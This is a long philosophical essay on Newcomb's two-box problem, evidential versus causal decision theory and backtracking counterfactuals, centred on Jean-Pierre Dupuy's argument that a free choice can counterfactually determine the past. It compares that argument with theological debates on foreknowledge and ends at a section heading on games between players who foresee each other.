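# Newcomb's problem and the dependence of the past on the future in Jean-Pierre Dupuy's philosophy of catastrophe

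## Newcomb's problem and the case for taking both boxes

Jean-Pierre Dupuy (born 1941) is a French philosopher with a background in mathematics and logic. He is based at the École Polytechnique in Paris and has taught for decades at Stanford. By his own account on Stanford's *Jean-Pierre Dupuy* page, much of his work since 2001 has dealt with catastrophes such as nuclear war, climate change and technologies that run out of control. He began this work with *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* (2002), published in English as *How to Think About Catastrophe* (2022). According to the interview *Time and Catastrophe*, he was the first chair of the ethics committee of France's nuclear safety authority.

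Dupuy holds that people fail to act on disasters they can foresee because they do not believe what they know. In *Rational Choice before the Apocalypse*, a 2005 conference paper, he traces this disbelief to an idea about time. Because people are free to act otherwise than they will, they conclude that the future is not real and so holds nothing to fear. Dupuy calls that inference a plain fallacy, and for the proof he cites several works, including his own 1992 paper on Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about two boxes of money. In the puzzle, a person has yet to make a free choice, but the contents of one box almost certainly match it already. Dupuy developed his own conception of time, "projected time", by thinking about how to choose in that position. In projected time, the future is fixed, and past and future determine each other.

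### The problem and its history

An agent stands in front of two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box, which philosophers call one-boxing, or she may take both, which they call two-boxing. Yesterday a predictor with an excellent record forecast her choice. If he forecast that she would take only the opaque box, he put the million in it; if he forecast that she would take both, he left it empty. She knows all of this, except which forecast he made. There are four possible results:

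| | He forecast one box (million inside) | He forecast two boxes (opaque box empty) |
|---|---|---|
| She takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, the philosopher Boris Kment describes a version of the problem in which the agent receives the opaque box as a gift whatever she does. Her only choice is whether to take the additional $1,000.

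William Newcomb, an American physicist, devised the problem in 1960 but never published it. He invented it to test his own ideas, and he favoured taking one box because he saw no reason to fight a God-like being (Wolpert and Benford, *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (2010)). Gregory Benford had worked with Newcomb and often discussed the puzzle with him. The philosopher Robert Nozick heard about it at a cocktail party through Martin Kruskal, a Princeton mathematician (David, in Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002)). Nozick wrote about it in his dissertation and then in an essay for a volume in honour of the philosopher Carl Hempel. A wave of papers followed, which the *Journal of Philosophy* called "Newcombmania". Martin Gardner introduced the problem to general readers in *Scientific American* in 1973, and he said his second column on it brought in more mail than any other he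 had written. Nozick returned to the problem in 1974 and 1993, as Schmidtz and Wright (2008) note in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*.

In *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, Nozick (1969) asks the reader to imagine a being, perhaps from a planet with advanced science, who has often predicted the reader's choices and those of similar people in this very situation, and has never been wrong so far as anyone knows. A correct forecast is therefore almost certain. Wolpert and Benford think the difference between near certainty and certainty matters. Some philosophers had argued that a perfect predictor amounts to a time machine, with the later choice causing the earlier forecast. By requiring only high accuracy, Nozick avoided backward causation. He put the question to many people and found them about equally divided, with "large numbers thinking that the opposing half is just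 being silly". A 2016 *Guardian* poll found a similar split.

### Expected values and the threshold

The usual way to choose under uncertainty is to calculate each option's expected value, which is the average of its possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. The one-boxer uses probabilities that are conditional on the choice, comparing how likely the million is given that the player takes one box with how likely it is given that the player takes both.

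Write p for the probability that the forecast is correct, and suppose for the moment that it is the same whichever choice the agent makes. If she takes one box, the million is there with probability p. If she takes both, the predictor foresaw it with probability p, and she gets $1,000; with probability 1 − p he was mistaken, and she gets $1,001,000. So:

- one box: p × 1,000,000
- both boxes: p × 1,000 + (1 − p) × 1,001,000 = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000p

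One-boxing has the higher value when 1,000,000p is greater than 1,001,000 − 1,000,000p, which means when p is greater than 0.5005. Kment works the example at 99 per cent accuracy, where one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. At 60 per cent, roughly the accuracy of a friend who knows the agent fairly well, the figures are $600,000 and $401,000. At 50 per cent, the accuracy of a coin toss, two-boxing comes out ahead by $501,000 to $500,000. The threshold is so low because the hidden prize is a thousand times the visible one. With a hidden prize M and a visible prize k, the threshold is ½ + k/2M, so a hidden prize of only $2,000 would raise it to 0.75.

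If the predictor is not equally accurate for both choices, one-boxing can have the lower conditional expectation even when his overall accuracy is high. A predictor who forecasts "one box" for everybody is right 90 per cent of the time if nine people in ten take one box. But he puts the million in every opaque box, so a two-boxer is certain of $1,001,000 and a one-boxer of $1,000,000. For one-boxing to have the higher conditional expectation, the forecast must vary with the choice. If the predictor is right about one-boxers with probability p₁ and about two-boxers with probability p₂, the sum p₁ + p₂ must be greater than 1.001. Kment's example meets this condition because his agent is 99 per cent confident that the forecast was correct "both unconditionally and conditionally on either option".

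The rule of choosing by these conditional expectations is called evidential decision theory because it treats the act as evidence about the state of the world. Its defenders have other arguments, but this calculation alone makes one-boxing look obvious to many people.

### The dominance argument

The case for taking both boxes does not depend on probabilities. By the time the agent chooses, the million is either in the opaque box or not. If it is there, taking both boxes brings $1,001,000 and taking only the opaque box brings $1,000,000. If it is not, taking both brings $1,000 and taking only the opaque box brings nothing. Taking both is therefore better by $1,000 whatever the predictor did. In game theory, two-boxing is said to *dominate* one-boxing, and a principle at least as respectable as that of expected value forbids choosing a dominated option. Nozick saw the puzzle as a conflict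 between these two principles.

Edmonds (2025), in *Thought experiment 14*, illustrates the argument by supposing that the far side of the opaque box is made of glass and a friend is looking in. The friend would advise taking both boxes, because if the million is there, it will not vanish when the agent reaches for the other box, and if it is not there, she may as well have the $1,000. Edmonds concedes that this failed to convince a slight majority of the *Guardian* readers who voted. The essay *Can you control the past?*, whose writer ultimately takes one box, admits the pull of the argument. The agent need not even ask the friend, because the answer is always the same. The writer feels the pull more strongly still if the predictor is a long-dead great-grandfather.

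Kment gives a close variant of the friend argument, which goes back to Nozick. It replaces the friend with the agent's own better-informed self. If she knew what was in the opaque box, she would take both boxes, whatever it contained. She already knows this, so it seems sensible for her to do now what she would do if she knew more.

A one-boxer will reply that the table is misleading because two of its four outcomes, $1,001,000 and nothing, hardly ever occur. The two-boxer can accept this, since she claims only that she does better with both boxes whichever column she is in.

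The more serious difficulty is that dominance reasoning of this form is sometimes absurd. Suppose a student is deciding whether to revise for tomorrow's exam or go to the cinema. She will either pass or fail, and in either case an evening at the cinema would have been more pleasant, so by this reasoning she should go. The argument treats the result as already fixed, when it depends on whether she revises. Dominance reasoning is legitimate only where the choice makes no difference to which possibility is realized. In Newcomb's problem, the contents of the opaque box depend on the agent's choice in one sense, since the predictor's past predictions have matched people's choices, but not in another, since he filled the box yesterday. The two-boxer's argument is only as good as her reasons for thinking that the second sense is the relevant one.

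### Causal and counterfactual dependence

Suppose Ann checks the weather forecast every morning and carries an umbrella if and only if it predicts rain. Today it predicted sun, so she left the umbrella at home. Whether she carries the umbrella depends *causally* on the forecast, because changing the forecast would change what she carries. The forecast does not depend causally on the umbrella. But someone who knows her habits can truthfully say, "If Ann had taken her umbrella today, the forecast would have been for rain." The forecast therefore depends *counterfactually* on the umbrella, which means that it would have been different if she had taken the umbrella.

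A statement of this kind, which goes from a change in the present back to a past change that would have led to it, is a *backtracking* counterfactual. Such statements are troublesome because another remark about Ann sounds just as true, though the two cannot both be right about the same imagined day: "If Ann had taken her umbrella today, she would have carried it about all day for nothing." This speaker keeps the forecast and the sunshine as they were and changes only whether Ann took her umbrella.

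Newcomb's problem has the same structure, with the predictor's forecast in place of the weather forecast. If the agent has taken both boxes and found the opaque one empty, whether she was unlucky to have chosen as she did depends on which counterfactual she considers. "If I had taken one box, the predictor would have foreseen it, and I would be a millionaire" is a backtracking counterfactual, while "If I had taken one box, I would have gone home with nothing" holds the past fixed.

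Dupuy's school stresses the difference between causal and counterfactual dependence. Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy (2014), in *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium*, accept that nothing done now has any causal effect on the past. They object to inferring from this that the forecast would have been the same had I chosen otherwise, an inference they think game theorists make without noticing. They point out that in physics events can vary together though neither causes the other, as measurements on a pair of entangled photons do. A two-boxer can agree, since the example of Ann and her umbrella shows the same thing. But *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* goes on to define counterfactual dependence as statistical dependence, a symmetrical relation that ignores the direction of time, and this makes the one-boxer's case too easy. The two-boxer accepts all the statistics, including that 99 one-boxers in 100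 find the million, but denies that she herself would have found it had she left the $1,000. Deciding whether she is entitled to deny this requires an account of what makes statements about what would have happened true.

The standard account of counterfactuals is that of the American philosopher David Lewis, who analyzed them in terms of possible worlds, or complete ways things might have gone. Roughly, "If A had happened, O would have happened" is true when O happens in the worlds where A happens that are most like the actual one. In the introduction to *Philosophical Papers Volume II*, Lewis judges similarity by match in particular matters of fact and conformity to the laws of nature. His essay on time's arrow, reprinted in the same volume, explains how to weigh one against the other.

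Suppose the world is deterministic, so that its past and laws together fix everything that happens, and that Ann left her umbrella behind. A world in which she takes it must then differ from ours in its past or break one of our laws. If it obeys all our laws, it must differ from ours at every earlier moment, because the same past under the same laws would lead to the same outcome. If it breaks one, it can match ours exactly until shortly before she leaves the house, when a small "miracle" violates our laws, perhaps no more than a few extra nerve cells firing in her head. She then takes the umbrella, and everything afterwards follows our laws. Lewis judges this second kind of world closer to ours because it matches our history perfectly up to the miracle and breaks our laws only slightly.

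On this account the past is almost entirely independent of what people do now, except for the brief run-up to the act. Lewis thought this explained why the past seems fixed and the future open. Different suppositions about the present lead to different futures but leave the past the same. For the agent with the empty box, the closest world in which she takes one box is one where the predictor still forecast "two boxes" yesterday and left the box empty. In that world he is wrong for once, and she gets nothing. Fourny and colleagues likewise describe the two-boxer as assuming that the forecast was correct but *could have turned out* wrong.

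Lewis knew that people use backtracking counterfactuals. He thought that counterfactuals are vague and that context settles how to read them, but he held that the backtracking reading needs a special context while the other is standard. That is doubtful as a description of how people talk, since the first remark about Ann needs no special context and people often make such remarks about those whose habits they know. Lewis also had a theoretical motive for treating the non-backtracking reading as standard. He analysed causation as counterfactual dependence between events, so the counterfactuals in his analysis must make later events depend on earlier ones. If they backtracked, Ann's umbrella would count as a cause of the weather forecast.

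Another objection concerns the miracles. If a reader had blinked once more than she did a moment ago, it is natural to think that the distant past would have been the same, and equally natural to think that the laws of nature would have been the same. In a deterministic world both cannot be true. Dorr (2016), in *Against Counterfactual Miracles*, sets out this puzzle, and Kment counts him among those who keep the laws and accept that the past would have been different. This view makes the past depend counterfactually on what one does, but it helps one-boxers less than they might hope. The differences in the past, as Kment remarks, may be very small, and a shift in the positions of some particles a century ago need not affect whether the box contains a million dollars. For the one-boxer's counterfactual to hold, the forecast has to differ, and that requires a reason to hold fixed the predictor's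 accuracy rather than yesterday's facts.

### Causal decision theory

The two-boxer's best reply to a charge of arbitrariness is that her way of reading counterfactuals tracks what acts *do*, and that a person deciding how to act wants to know what her acts will do. Causal decision theory is the general form of this thought: choose the act whose effects have the highest expected value. Its best-known version, which Robert Stalnaker, Allan Gibbard and William Harper put forward in the 1970s, measures the worth of an act A as follows:

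U(A) = Σ Cr(A □→ O) × V(O)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes O. V(O) is the value of an outcome, and Cr is the agent's credence, her degree of belief between 0 and 1. The boxed arrow stands for the non-backtracking counterfactual "if I were to do A, O would come about". Evidential decision theory uses the same formula, except that it weights each outcome's value by the probability of the outcome *given* the act instead of the probability that the act *would lead to* the outcome.

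In Newcomb's problem that one change reverses the verdict. Let q be the agent's credence that the million is in the opaque box. Since nothing she does now would alter the contents, q goes into the calculation for both acts:

- one box: q × 1,000,000
- both boxes: q × 1,001,000 + (1 − q) × 1,000 = q × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Taking both boxes is worth exactly $1,000 more than taking one, whatever q is. This is the dominance argument again, as a special case of a general rule. The rule also handles the student correctly. An evening of revision would raise her chance of passing, so the probability of a pass differs between the two acts.

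An agent can follow causal decision theory and still expect a poor result. If she is certain, as a convinced two-boxer might be, that she will take both boxes, she should think it 99 per cent likely that the predictor foresaw this, which puts q at 0.01. She then values taking both boxes at $11,000 and taking only the opaque one at $10,000, so she takes both, though she expects the opaque box to be empty. If she had instead been certain that she would take one box, the values would have been $991,000 and $990,000, and the theory would still have advised taking both.

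### "Why aren't you rich?"

One-boxers ask why, if two-boxing is the rational choice, the rational people end up poor. Suppose a thousand people play against the predictor who is right 99 times in a hundred, and half take one box while half take both. The one-boxers leave with $990,000 each on average and the two-boxers with $11,000. *Newcomb's Problem*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, argues that people who take one box tend to end up rich, people who take both tend to end up poor, and it is better to be rich. The Cambridge philosopher Arif Ahmed, who debated the problem with Edmonds in the *Guardian*, wrote that if he had to choose between being rational and being rich, he would take the money every time.

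The two-boxer accepts all the figures. She replies that the predictor pays people for being disposed to leave $1,000 behind, and that he paid or withheld the money before anyone chose, so her choice can't affect it. Irrational people may well prosper in this game, but that doesn't make their choice rational. If a rich eccentric rewarded people for believing that two and two make five, nobody would revise arithmetic because of it.

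She can also point out that the averages compare people who faced different boxes. Of the thousand players, 500 faced a full opaque box. Among them, 495 took one box and left with $1,000,000 each, and 5 took both and left with $1,001,000 each. The other 500 faced an empty opaque box. Among them, 5 took one box and left with nothing, and 495 took both and left with $1,000 each. Within each group, the two-boxers are $1,000 ahead. They are poorer overall because nearly all of them faced an empty opaque box, and nothing they did on the day could have changed that.

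This is a good answer, but it does not settle the dispute. The averages in the taunt restate the one-boxer's conditional expectations, with groups of people in place of probabilities, and sorting players by the boxes they faced restates the dominance table. Anyone who already thought one of the two calculations relevant will still think so. The exchange does reveal a drawback of causal decision theory. If the agent could turn herself into a dependable one-boxer *before* the predictor made his forecast, by long training or by a promise she could not break, the theory would recommend doing so, because that would be a cause of his forecast. Once he has made the forecast, it recommends taking both boxes. Its followers therefore have reason to wish they were people who would not follow it when the time came to choose. Two-boxers find nothing odd in this, since a world can be set up to penalise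 any virtue, but one-boxers find it very odd that a theory of how to get what one wants should predictably leave its followers with $1,000.

### What the agent may hold fixed

Wolpert and Benford try to dissolve the problem by showing that one-boxers and two-boxers are playing different games. The games differ in how the agent and the predictor control the probabilities of the choice and the forecast. In the one-boxer's game, the agent sets the probability of each choice and the predictor sets the probability of each forecast *given* each choice, so she cannot change his accuracy. In the two-boxer's game, the predictor sets the probability of each forecast and the agent then chooses independently of it, so she cannot change the forecast. Wolpert and Benford prove that the two arrangements are incompatible. If the predictor's accuracy stays at 99 per cent whatever she does, switching from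 two boxes to one changes the probability that the million is there. If that probability stays fixed, switching changes his accuracy. They conclude that Newcomb never specified which game is being played and that each answer is correct for its own game.

Few two-boxers would accept that the dispute is a draw, because the story specifies that the predictor acted yesterday and that nothing done today causes what he did. For a causal decision theorist, that is enough to establish what the agent cannot affect. The theorist is relying on a principle philosophers call the fixity of the past, which says that whatever a person does now, everything that has already happened stays as it is. Few one-boxers would deny this principle if it meant only that nobody can now cause yesterday's events. But they deny that it requires the agent to treat the forecast as fixed when she compares her options, since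 she has every reason to believe that it matches whatever she decides.

One-boxers still need a decision theory of their own, however. The two-boxer's formula applies well beyond the boxes and gives sensible advice in most ordinary cases. In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of artificial intelligence who takes one box himself, reports the common complaint that verbal arguments for one-boxing are easy to make, but a good decision theory that recommends one box without giving absurd results elsewhere is hard to find. Dupuy's loop in time and the rivals to causal decision theory are attempts to supply one, and all of them depend on whether a person who is deciding what to do may hold the past fixed.

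## Dupuy's argument that the past can depend on a free choice

Dupuy answered that question in two papers. "Two Temporalities, Two Rationalities" (1992) reexamined Newcomb's problem. "Philosophical Foundations of a New Concept of Equilibrium in the Social Sciences" (2000) contrasted projected time with occurring time and added some conjectures about games. Both papers rest on the claim that an agent can have a *counterfactual power over the past*. An agent has this power if there is something she is free to do and, had she done it, the past would have been different. She need not be able to cause or change any past event.

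### The argument step by step

Dupuy restated the argument in his later paper with Fourny and Reiche. Set out in steps, the version that Fourny and colleagues give runs like this:

1. The predictor is right about the agent's choice, and he would also have been right had she chosen differently.
2. The agent is free to take one box and free to take both.
3. Suppose she takes one box. By step 1, the predictor foresaw this and put the million in the opaque box.
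4. By step 2, she could have taken both. Had she done so, then by step 1 he would have foreseen that instead, and the opaque box would have been empty.
5. So what the predictor did yesterday depends counterfactually on what she does today.
6. Nothing she does today causes anything that happened yesterday, so the dependence is not causal.
7. In weighing her options she should therefore compare $1,000,000 with $1,000, and take one box.

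The argument depends mostly on step 1. Dupuy calls a predictor who satisfies it an "essential predictor". Fourny (2018) explains in *On the Importance of Correlations in Rational Choice* that such a predictor is right in every possible world, including the actual one. The results of $1,001,000 and nothing are rare with a merely reliable predictor but impossible with an essential one.

This rules out the two-boxer's usual reading of the counterfactual. She holds that if a one-boxer had taken both boxes, the million would still have been there, because the closest possible world on Lewis's ranking has the same past. But no possible world contains an essential predictor, a forecast of one box and a player who takes both. The closest world in which the one-boxer takes both must have a different past, so step 4 holds even for someone who thinks backtracking is usually a mistake.

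Dupuy does not call two-boxers irrational. In the view of Fourny and colleagues, one-boxers and two-boxers both choose correctly given what they believe would have happened had they chosen otherwise, and they disagree only about whether the earlier prediction is counterfactually independent of the choice.

Economic models of competition between two firms use a similar pair of assumptions. In Cournot's model, each firm sets its output while treating the other's as given. In Stackelberg's model, one firm moves first and takes into account how the other will respond. Fourny and colleagues liken the two-boxer to a Cournot firm and the one-boxer to a Stackelberg leader. Unlike an ordinary leader, though, the one-boxer moves second, because the predictor responds to her choice by anticipating it the day before.

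Fourny fits this into the textbook account of rational choice, which assumes that people have rational preferences, maximize, and act independently on full and relevant information. Dupuy keeps the first two assumptions but replaces independence. He has people assume that others can predict their actions, so what others did earlier is correlated with what the people themselves do now. Wolpert and Benford, whose later work Fourny and colleagues cite as a parallel, also trace the two answers to Newcomb's problem to two ways of linking choice and forecast, but they attribute the difference to the game rather than, as Dupuy does, to the player.

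### Infallible foreknowledge and freedom

Steps 1 and 2 seem to conflict. If the predictor cannot be wrong and he forecast "one box" yesterday, it is hard to see how the agent is free to take both boxes today. Theologians have long faced the same difficulty about God, who is supposed to know in advance what people will freely do. Plantinga (1986), in *On Ockham's Way Out*, distinguishes a bad argument that foreknowledge destroys freedom from a good one.

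The fact that God knew Paul would mow his lawn does not show that Paul had to mow it and was not free to leave it. Thomas Aquinas explained why. It is necessary that *if* God knows Paul will mow, then Paul will mow, but it does not follow that, if God knows this, Paul's mowing is itself necessary. Likewise, anyone we see sitting must be sitting, but he may have been free to stand. An essential predictor guarantees that forecast and choice match, but does not determine which matching pair occurs.

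The good argument, which Plantinga quotes from the American theologian Jonathan Edwards, relies on the fixity of the past. No one can control what has already happened, or anything that necessarily follows from it. Suppose God knew eighty years ago that Paul would mow his lawn this afternoon. That knowledge is in the past, and Paul's mowing necessarily follows from it, so Paul cannot refrain. With Dupuy's predictor in God's place, the argument is an objection to step 2, because if the predictor forecast "one box" yesterday, the agent can no longer take both.

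According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foreknowledge and Free Will*, philosophers broadly agree that an argument of this kind is valid, so anyone who wants to keep both foreknowledge and freedom must reject a premise. Boethius and Aquinas held that God is outside time, so his beliefs have no date. Dupuy cannot give this reply, because his predictor filled the box yesterday. The medieval philosopher William of Ockham denied that all of the past is necessary.

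Ockham noticed that some statements are about the past only in their wording. "Paul mowed in 1981" is strictly about the past, and once it is true nobody can do anything about it. But until 1 January 2000, the truth of "Paul correctly believed that the sun would rise on 1 January 2000" depends on whether the sun will rise that day. Plantinga calls facts like the one about mowing hard facts about the past and facts like the one about Paul's correct belief soft facts. He thinks that only hard facts are plausibly beyond our control, but admits that nobody has a precise test for telling the two apart.

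If God *could not* hold a false belief, then "eighty years ago, God believed that Paul would mow in 1999" cannot be true unless Paul mows in 1999. The statement is therefore partly about 1999, which makes it a soft fact. It looks like a hard fact because a belief seems to concern only the believer's state of mind at the time.

Plantinga applies the same distinction to a variant of Edwards's argument that the philosopher Nelson Pike proposed in 1965. It concerns a God who could not hold a false belief and a man called Jones, who mowed his lawn last Saturday, as God had always believed he would. If Jones could have refrained, Pike argued, then he could have done something that would have made God's belief false, or something that would have brought it about that God did not hold the belief, or something that would have brought it about that God did not exist. Pike thought all three absurd.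 Plantinga accepts the second on a modest reading. Jones could not have brought it about that God both held the belief and did not hold it. But he could have done something such that, if he had done it, God would never have held it. This is step 4 of Dupuy's argument. (Pike's last option matters for Newcomb's problem too, since step 4 assumes that the predictor would still have been there to make a forecast.)

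Plantinga finds it ironic that foreknowledge does threaten freedom if God is omniscient but might not have been, because God's past beliefs are then hard facts like anyone else's. They are soft only if God is *essentially* omniscient. Dupuy's essential predictor is the same figure without the theology, and his argument can be read as Plantinga's with a monetary payoff added. The similarity between the two arguments is easier to establish than Dupuy's debt to Plantinga. Fourny, who explains the term "essential predictor", cites no theologian.

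If this is right, the answer to Newcomb's problem should depend on the kind of predictor. In *Kompatybilizm teologiczny a problem Newcomba*, Kuźniar concludes that it is rational to take both boxes if the predictor is only a supreme scientist, but only one if he is an essentially omniscient God. In the second case the backtracking counterfactual is true, and Kuźniar argues that the agent can still choose otherwise.

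Some philosophers still feel that an act cannot be free if somebody already knows for certain how it will turn out. Taylor Cyr illustrates this intuition with a story about time travel. Artemis asks Bernie for the combination to the lock on his time machine. He hesitates and then tells her the truth, and she later uses the machine to go back and watch him hesitate. The older Artemis is not nervous about what he will say, and Cyr takes her calm as a sign that Bernie was never free to lie. Law, in *Time Travel, Foreknowledge, and Dependence*, replies that nervousness depends on what is possible given one's evidence, not on what an agent has the power to do. He compares the mistake to that of a child who hears that his mother "must have gone to work" and asks who forced her to. Artemis's evidence rules out a lie, but nothing compels Bernie to tell the truth, and he could have lied. The reply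 works equally well for Dupuy, since a predictor may be certain of an agent's choice without making her any less free.

### The banknotes in the box

Even so, the parallel with God's beliefs is incomplete, because Newcomb's predictor also puts money in a box. The fact about his forecast is soft, but "There were banknotes in the box at noon yesterday" looks as hard as a fact about the past can be. A passer-by could have photographed them, and their presence implies nothing about today's choice unless we add who put them there and by what rule. Yet if the forecast would have been different had the agent chosen otherwise, the banknotes would have been somewhere else too. Anyone who accepts step 4 therefore has to grant the agent counterfactual power over hard facts as well as soft ones. Plantinga says that Ockham's way out has "startling implications", and this is surely one of them.

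Law defends a position that could apply to the banknotes. He holds that if a past fact obtains *because of* what someone does, it need not limit what she is free to do, and he is inclined to extend this to some hard facts. He requires that the past fact would not have obtained without the act, and that this is so because the act at least partly explains the fact. Bernie's honesty explains why the older Artemis is there, since it gave her the combination, which eventually led to her trip. Law argues that her presence therefore cannot force him to tell the truth, any more than straps could hold someone in a chair if they exerted no force on her and were there only because she had decided to stay seated.

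Dupuy's argument supplies only the first part of Law's relation, that the forecast would have been different if the agent had chosen differently. It doesn't explain what about the choice accounts for this. Step 6 rules out the obvious explanation, that the choice causes the forecast. Some philosophers think that the truth about the future explains God's beliefs without causing them. This is at least intelligible for a being whose beliefs cannot fail to match the truth, but much less so for a predictor who studied the agent yesterday. Her character and habits explain both his forecast and her choice. Dupuy is left with a correlation and a stipulation that it would hold whatever she did.

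Lewis's analysis of causation as counterfactual dependence between events would also make steps 5 and 6 contradict each other, so Dupuy has to reject it. The example of entangled photons gives him some reason to do so.

### What a record of success can show

So far as anyone knows, Nozick's being has never been wrong. That record is evidence about choices people actually made, while step 1 also concerns choices they did not make. Similarly, a thermometer stuck at 20 degrees gives a correct reading every day in a room that is always at 20 degrees, but it would have been wrong if the room had been warmer.

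The predictor's record is better than the thermometer's, because it includes both one-boxers and two-boxers and he told them apart. But each of these people chose only once in front of him. Suppose that he studies faces, that he has learned to recognize the look of people who are one-boxers by temperament, and that people rarely act out of character. His record will be close to perfect. Suppose also that a player with that look takes one box and finds the million. If she had taken both boxes on a whim, her face yesterday and the forecast would have been the same, and she would have left with $1,001,000. His record alone would not distinguish him from an essential predictor.

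Doubts of this kind are nearly as old as the problem. Weber (2016) notes that early discussions based the predictor's accuracy on past observations, and he cites two philosophers who found this evidence inadequate. George Schlesinger argued in 1974 that no amount of it could raise the agent's confidence in the predictor. Howard Sobel objected in 1988 that the agent cannot be sure beforehand that she is unable to falsify the prediction, whatever it is. Schlesinger's claim seems too strong, since a long run of successes should make anyone more confident that the next prediction will be correct. Sobel's objection is better because it concerns what the agent is able to do, and a record of people who did not falsify their predictions does not show that she is unable to falsify hers.

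The essay *Newcomb's Problem as an Epistemic Rorschach Test* argues that no simulation can predict a purely random physical process, but a predictor can still be very accurate about people whose inclinations are far from the tipping point. If this explains his success, he is right because few people are near that point, and his record doesn't show what he would have predicted for someone who switched at the last moment.

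An experimenter could get better evidence by having each player toss a coin after the predictor had filled the boxes, and choose accordingly. If the forecasts still matched the choices, the theory about faces would be refuted. But unless the predictor knew enough physics to foresee the coin tosses, the experimenter would have varied the choices at random and found the forecasts varying with them, which is how scientists ordinarily identify a cause. The evidence that best supported step 1 would thus count against step 6 and make Dupuy's alternative theory unnecessary. Price and Liu (2018), in *"Click!" Bait for Causalists*, point out that if declining the $1,000 *causes* the predictor to have put in the million, causal decision theory also recommends taking one box. They think this creates a difficulty for causal decision theorists, who must then explain how they know that the causal facts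 are the ordinary ones. Dupuy therefore needs a dependence that is firm enough to act on but would not show up as causation.

Dupuy could require less of the predictor. No human forecaster could be right in every possible world, since in some of them he has a fever that day. In practice it would be enough for him to be right in the worlds the agent has to consider, which are the closest one in which she takes one box and the closest one in which she takes both. But to say that he is right in the closest world where she chooses differently is to say that, if she had chosen differently, he would have foreseen it. Step 4 would then be a premise of the argument instead of following from an independent premise about the predictor. The argument is therefore compelling if the predictor could not be wrong, but if he merely never has been wrong, it assumes what the two-boxer denies.

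### Whether a true counterfactual is a reason to act

Someone might accept Dupuy's argument up to step 6 and still reject step 7. A well-known example from the American philosopher John Martin Fischer supports rejecting it. Mackie (2021) presents the example in *Ability, relevant possibilities, and the fixity of the past* in order to answer it. On Monday a boy slips on an icy patch on Sam's pavement and injures himself badly, which disturbs Sam deeply. On Tuesday Sam wonders whether to go ice-skating. Sam's character is such that if he were to decide to go, the accident would not have happened.

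Fischer is willing to accept that backtracking counterfactual, but he insists that it would be absurd for Sam to put on his skates for the boy's sake. He explains that a person can only add to the past as it is given. People who reject this fixity of the past must say that Sam, who is able to go skating, has access to a possible world without the accident. Fischer sees no reason they could then give Sam for ignoring that world when he decides. A two-boxer would compare the one-boxer to Sam skating for the boy's sake, because the one-boxer gives up $1,000 so that yesterday may have gone well.

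Mackie first suspects that the word "access" is ambiguous. A possible world may be relevant to whether Sam has the ability to skate even if he cannot get to it from where he is. But she is willing to grant Sam the stranger ability too, because she thinks a simpler principle explains the absurdity. According to her Knowledge Principle, it is not appropriate to aim at something that requires p to be true if one knows that p is false. Sam knows that the boy fell. He may be able to act in a world without the accident, but he knows that he will not do so on Tuesday, whether he skates or stays at home.

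The principle also holds for the future. Susan could work hard for next month's exam, but she knows that she won't. It would be silly of her to make an expensive application to a graduate programme that requires a good result, if her aim is to get in. Nothing in the past stands in her way, and she is able to do the work, but the aim is foolish because she knows it will fail. If Mackie is right, Sam's case involves the same mistake, and it makes no special difference that the accident is in the past.

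Mackie discusses an earlier diagnosis by André Gallois, who held that a deliberator may not rely on a counterfactual in which they would lack relevant knowledge they now have. If the boy had not fallen, Sam would not know that he fell, so Sam may not reason from the supposition that the boy did not fall. Fischer and Garrett Pendergraft objected that this rule was ad hoc. Mackie believes that her own rule avoids this objection because it is plausible independently of puzzles about the past.

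Mackie does not discuss Newcomb's problem, but her principle distinguishes the one-boxer from Sam. The agent does not know whether the million is in the opaque box, so nothing she knows rules out leaving with it. The absurdity of Sam's skating for the boy's sake therefore gives her no reason to take both boxes. If the box were made of glass and she could see that it was empty, leaving the $1,000 in order to become a millionaire would be as foolish as Sam's skating, even if the predictor would have foreseen a different choice.

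So the reply defends one-boxing only when the relevant part of the past is hidden from the chooser. This limits Dupuy, who wants to apply his reasoning to games in which players can see every earlier move. The reply also only removes one argument for treating the past as fixed, without giving any positive reason to think that the past depends on anyone's choice.

### An axiom or a fact about the predictor

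Fourny says that people may assume such dependence exists. He compares the independence of past and present choice to Euclid's parallel axiom. Geometers can accept the axiom, or replace it and get a different, equally consistent geometry. In the same way, game theorists can assume that earlier moves are independent of later ones or correlated with them, and build a theory on either assumption. He says neither choice makes an agent more or less rational. Fourny and colleagues add that for their purposes, players need only *believe* that others read their minds. In *Temps et rationalité*, Dupuy (1994) discusses behaviour that many call irrational and describes an agent who gives *herself* a power over the past.

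Fourny supports the comparison by appealing again to the symmetry of correlation. But a falling barometer is correlated with a coming storm, and it doesn't follow that there would have been a storm if someone had pushed the needle down.

The comparison with Euclid's axiom supports Dupuy less well than it seems to. Mathematicians may work with whichever geometry they like, but surveyors and astronomers need the one that measurement shows to fit physical space. Similarly, an agent facing two boxes faces a particular predictor, and either his forecast would have been different if she had chosen differently or it would not. Fourny and colleagues say that Newcomb's story deliberately leaves this open, and as long as it does, they can fairly call both one-boxers and two-boxers rational. But step 1 of Dupuy's argument settles the question. If the predictor is essential and the agent knows it, a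 two-boxer who assumes independence makes a mistake that costs her $999,000. If he only reads faces, a one-boxer who assumes dependence makes a mistake that costs her $1,000. Dupuy's argument for one-boxing therefore fits poorly with his tolerance towards two-boxers, because it relies on a premise that makes them wrong.

An agent who does not know which kind of predictor she faces need not pick an axiom. Let r be her credence that the forecast would have matched whatever she chose. With the remaining credence, 1 − r, she thinks that the contents are what they are regardless, with some probability q that the million is there. Then:

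- one box: r × 1,000,000 + (1 − r) × q × 1,000,000
- both boxes: r × 1,000 + (1 − r) × (q × 1,000,000 + 1,000)

Subtracting the second line from the first cancels the terms with q and leaves r × 1,000,000 − 1,000. Taking one box is therefore better whenever r is above one in a thousand. A strict two-boxer can object that only causal dependence should enter the calculation, or she can put r below a thousandth, which seems reasonable for most human forecasters. Either way, she would be arguing about how this predictor works and which facts about him bear on her choice, and she could do that without adopting a new conception of time.

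## Games between players who foresee each other

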